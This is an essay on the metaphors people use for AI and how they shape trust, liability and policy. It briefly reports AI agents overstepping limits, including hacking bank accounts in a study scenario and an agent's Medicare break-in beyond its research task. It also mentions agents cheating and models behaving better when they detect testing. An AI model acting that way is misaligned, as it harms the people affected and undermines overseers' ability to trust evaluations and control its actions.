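The largest study of AI metaphors is a survey, not an experiment. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans what AI is like and why. They collected answers in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted 11,790 usable ones into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. They used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent. According to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, the journal version of the study, published in January 2026, also reports that perceived competence fell.

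The metaphors and scores together account for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trust AI. People who call it a thief, for example, tend to trust it less. Making Science Public takes this as evidence that metaphors can manipulate trust, but Cheng and colleagues let people pick their own metaphors. An illustrator who thinks an AI company copied her drawings may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. To test whether the word causes distrust, researchers would have to choose at random who reads it, as they did with metaphors for crime.

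In a 2025 paper on radiology, summarised by Making Science Public, Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue that calling AI an "assistant" or an "ally" treats it as something that could be responsible for a diagnosis, whereas calling it a "tool" leaves the radiologist accountable. Their ethical argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence about whether radiologists who say "assistant" check their scans less carefully.

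In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), fifty people read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which the system does by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. Because everyone read the same story, the result can't show whether people blame an AI more when it is called an "agent" than when it is called a "tool". Researchers could test this directly by describing the same break-in to two groups, using "agent" for one and "tool" for the other, and asking who should pay. The answer would matter in court because nobody can collect damages from a program, and jurors who blame the program might not hold the company that ran it liable.

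### Fifty-five comparisons

A comparison that moves few voters can still have large effects if it moves a judge or a general. Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher, collected 55 comparisons for the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them into five groups, according to what they describe:

- what AI is, such as a brain or a black box
- how it works, such as an agent or a pattern-matcher
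- how people relate to it, such as a tool or an animal
- what people use it for, such as an adviser or a weapon
- its side effects, such as pollution or a global catastrophe

The printing press has no entry of its own and could go in more than one group, because a speaker who mentions Gutenberg may be describing either what AI is or how large its effects will be. Qadri and colleagues criticize this vagueness.

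Some comparisons may have influenced policy. The US military long called the internet "cyberspace", another place to fight alongside land, sea, air and space, and Maas thinks this helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. The influence could also have run the other way, since officers who wanted a new command had a reason to like the word. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) argues that calling AI development a "race" draws attention to speed and away from safety. Stone also warns that researchers define "frame" in so many ways that they sometimes credit frames with effects that don't follow from the theory.

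Maas thinks an analogy can't really be "wrong", only "more tenuous" or less suitable for some purpose. This makes sense for a bare comparison, since people can call data the new oil, sunlight or labour without saying anything false. Those who call it oil are usually thinking about trade and rivalry between countries, while those who call it sunlight want everyone to share it, and those who call it labour want somebody to get paid.

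But an analogy used to draw a conclusion can be wrong because its history is false, as with the sultans' supposed ban on printing, or because its forecast fails. Maas himself describes a copyright case in which artists' lawyers called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of the artists' pictures. Critics instead compared a generator to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Whether a model stores copies is a question of fact, so an analogy that relies on a false answer is unsuitable for any purpose.

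### Five alternatives to the press

People who reject the comparison with printing often offer another. That comparison needs the same test, which is whether AI shares the cause of what happened in the earlier case.

| Comparison | What it shares with AI | What people conclude | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nearly every industry can use it | The gains will come slowly, as people reorganise their work | Electric current doesn't choose what to do |
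| Markets and bureaucracies | They condense what many people know, and can do harm that nobody intended | Society can manage AI with audits and appeals | Clerks can refuse an order or explain a decision |
| An employee or delegate | Acts for someone else, with some discretion | Whoever gives the orders should pay for the damage | Employees fear dismissal, and nobody can copy them |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments compete for it, and a disaster could be enormous | Countries need treaties and inspectors | Bombs have no everyday use, and nobody can download uranium |
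| A new species | May pursue goals and outdo people | AI will displace us | People decide how to train AI |

The five comparisons belong to four of Maas's groups, so accepting one doesn't always mean rejecting the others. AI could resemble electricity in its range of uses and an employee in how it carries out a task.

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite comparison for AI is electricity. It shows fairly well how slowly factories change, but it is a poor guide to safety. A factory owner could expect much the same current from any supplier, whereas AI agents from different developers cheat at very different rates.

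Farrell and colleagues' comparison with markets and bureaucracies works well for a model that decides who gets a loan. It suggests giving rejected applicants a right of appeal. But an appeal helps because a second official reviews the case independently. If the bank sends the appeal to another copy of the same model, that copy will probably repeat the mistake.

The employee is the best of the five comparisons for deciding who pays for harm. In English and American law, employers usually have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work and can train and supervise the worker, which is also true of a company that runs an AI agent. The exception is when the employee goes off on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. OpenAI might say that the Medicare break-in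 in Canberra was a frolic, because it had asked the agent only for research on medical spending. But the exception makes sense because employees have private lives, and the agent was there only because of its work for OpenAI.

This comparison also suggests an answer to the question about permission. Most jobs don't require a licence, but pilots and surgeons need one because of the damage they could do. Similarly, a government might require licences for agents only in particular kinds of work. However, test results may predict later behaviour less reliably for agents than for pilots, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. A pilot who lands safely in a test will probably land safely the following week.

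Supporters of the nuclear comparison often want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They can point out that in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and that only about nine have them today. Treaties and inspections probably helped, but so did American alliances and the cost of building a bomb, and historians would have to separate these causes just as they do for print. Inspection works partly because enriching uranium takes a large plant. Training the biggest AI models also takes large buildings full of chips, which inspectors could perhaps monitor. A finished model would be much harder to monitor, because a thief could carry it out on a few disks.

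Scott Alexander compares AI to a new species when he counts the human ancestors whose successors replaced them. Those successors evolved through natural selection, which favours animals that look after themselves. AI systems get their habits from training that people design, so dog breeding may be a closer comparison. Breeders wanted obedient animals and mostly got them, but they also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. This comparison is less frightening, but breeders never had to manage dogs smarter than themselves. The argument that AI will displace us would be stronger if it relied on how training affects AI systems rather than on the fate of the Neanderthals.

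### Rewriting a slogan

Four steps are enough to turn a comparison into something that a reader can check:

1. Name the property that the two cases share.
2. State exactly what you infer from it.
3. Name the difference most likely to break the inference.
4. Say what evidence would change your verdict.

The argument "People were afraid of the printing press too, and it gave us modern science, so there's no need to worry about AI" compares the two technologies by the fear they caused. That fear had nothing to do with why print was useful, and people were also afraid of poison gas. A better basis for the comparison is that both technologies make instruction cheap.

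No history of printing could support the inference that there's no need to worry about AI, because that inference covers everything from homework to human extinction. The history does support a narrower inference. Dittmar thinks print helped ports most because merchants there could use printed bookkeeping manuals, so the writer might infer that AI will help people who already have a use for what it teaches.

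The difference most likely to break this inference is that a manual gave every reader the same worked examples, so one merchant could warn another about a mistake on a particular page. A chatbot may give each user a different mistake. As for evidence, researchers could assign some shopkeepers to learn from a chatbot and others from a manual, and compare their accounts a year later. The sentence then becomes:

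Printed manuals taught merchants to keep accounts, and AI tutors could do the same for shopkeepers, because both make instruction cheap. But a chatbot may make different mistakes with different users, so they may be less able to warn each other than readers of a manual, whose copies all contained the same mistakes. The comparison is wrong if shopkeepers taught by chatbot keep worse accounts after a year than those taught from a manual.

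The revised comparison is more than twice as long as the original, and it no longer says whether to worry about AI because the history of bookkeeping never supported that conclusion. A headline could still say that AI might teach bookkeeping as cheaply as print did, if somebody checks the sums. It's also sensible to put the limit right next to the comparison, because a caveat in the last paragraph comes too late if Thibodeau and Boroditsky are right that an early metaphor affects how people take in what follows.

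Maas recommends similar questions, such as which features a metaphor highlights and which it hides. He also suggests asking what other metaphor would fit the same features, a quick way to find the difference in step 3. For instance, comparing AI to a private tutor instead of a printed manual raises the question of whether the tutor knows the subject.

### Should people give up analogies?

After so many faulty comparisons, a reader may want to drop them altogether, which is roughly what the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra advised for computers in 1988. He thought that people could understand something radically new only by refusing to link it with what they already knew. He also wanted programmers to stop calling their mistakes "bugs", because the word suggests that the mistake crept in while the programmer wasn't looking. Making Science Public similarly objects that "hallucination",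 the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts, can shift the blame from the developer to the model.

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports Maas's reply that regulators and courts probably have no choice but to compare AI with earlier technologies. Judges are supposed to treat like cases alike, so they have to decide which cases are alike. But Maas warns that comparisons become riskier the further they get from the details of the technology.

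Replacing an analogy with a definition doesn't remove the problem either. Maas cites research finding that AI researchers mostly define AI by what the software does, while policymakers more often define it by comparison with human performance. Precise wording can fail too. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but it didn't strictly cover a Soviet weapon that travelled only part of the way round the Earth.

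Dijkstra's advice to give up analogies is good wherever people can study AI directly. Gray Swan could measure how often agents cheat without comparing them with employees, and the comparison could not have improved the figures, though it was still useful for raising the question of who should pay. Effects that are decades away can't be measured yet, and it is hard to forecast them without analogies. Even a forecaster who never mentions the printing press, and assumes that the next ten years will be like the last ten, is comparing future AI with the technology of the past decade.
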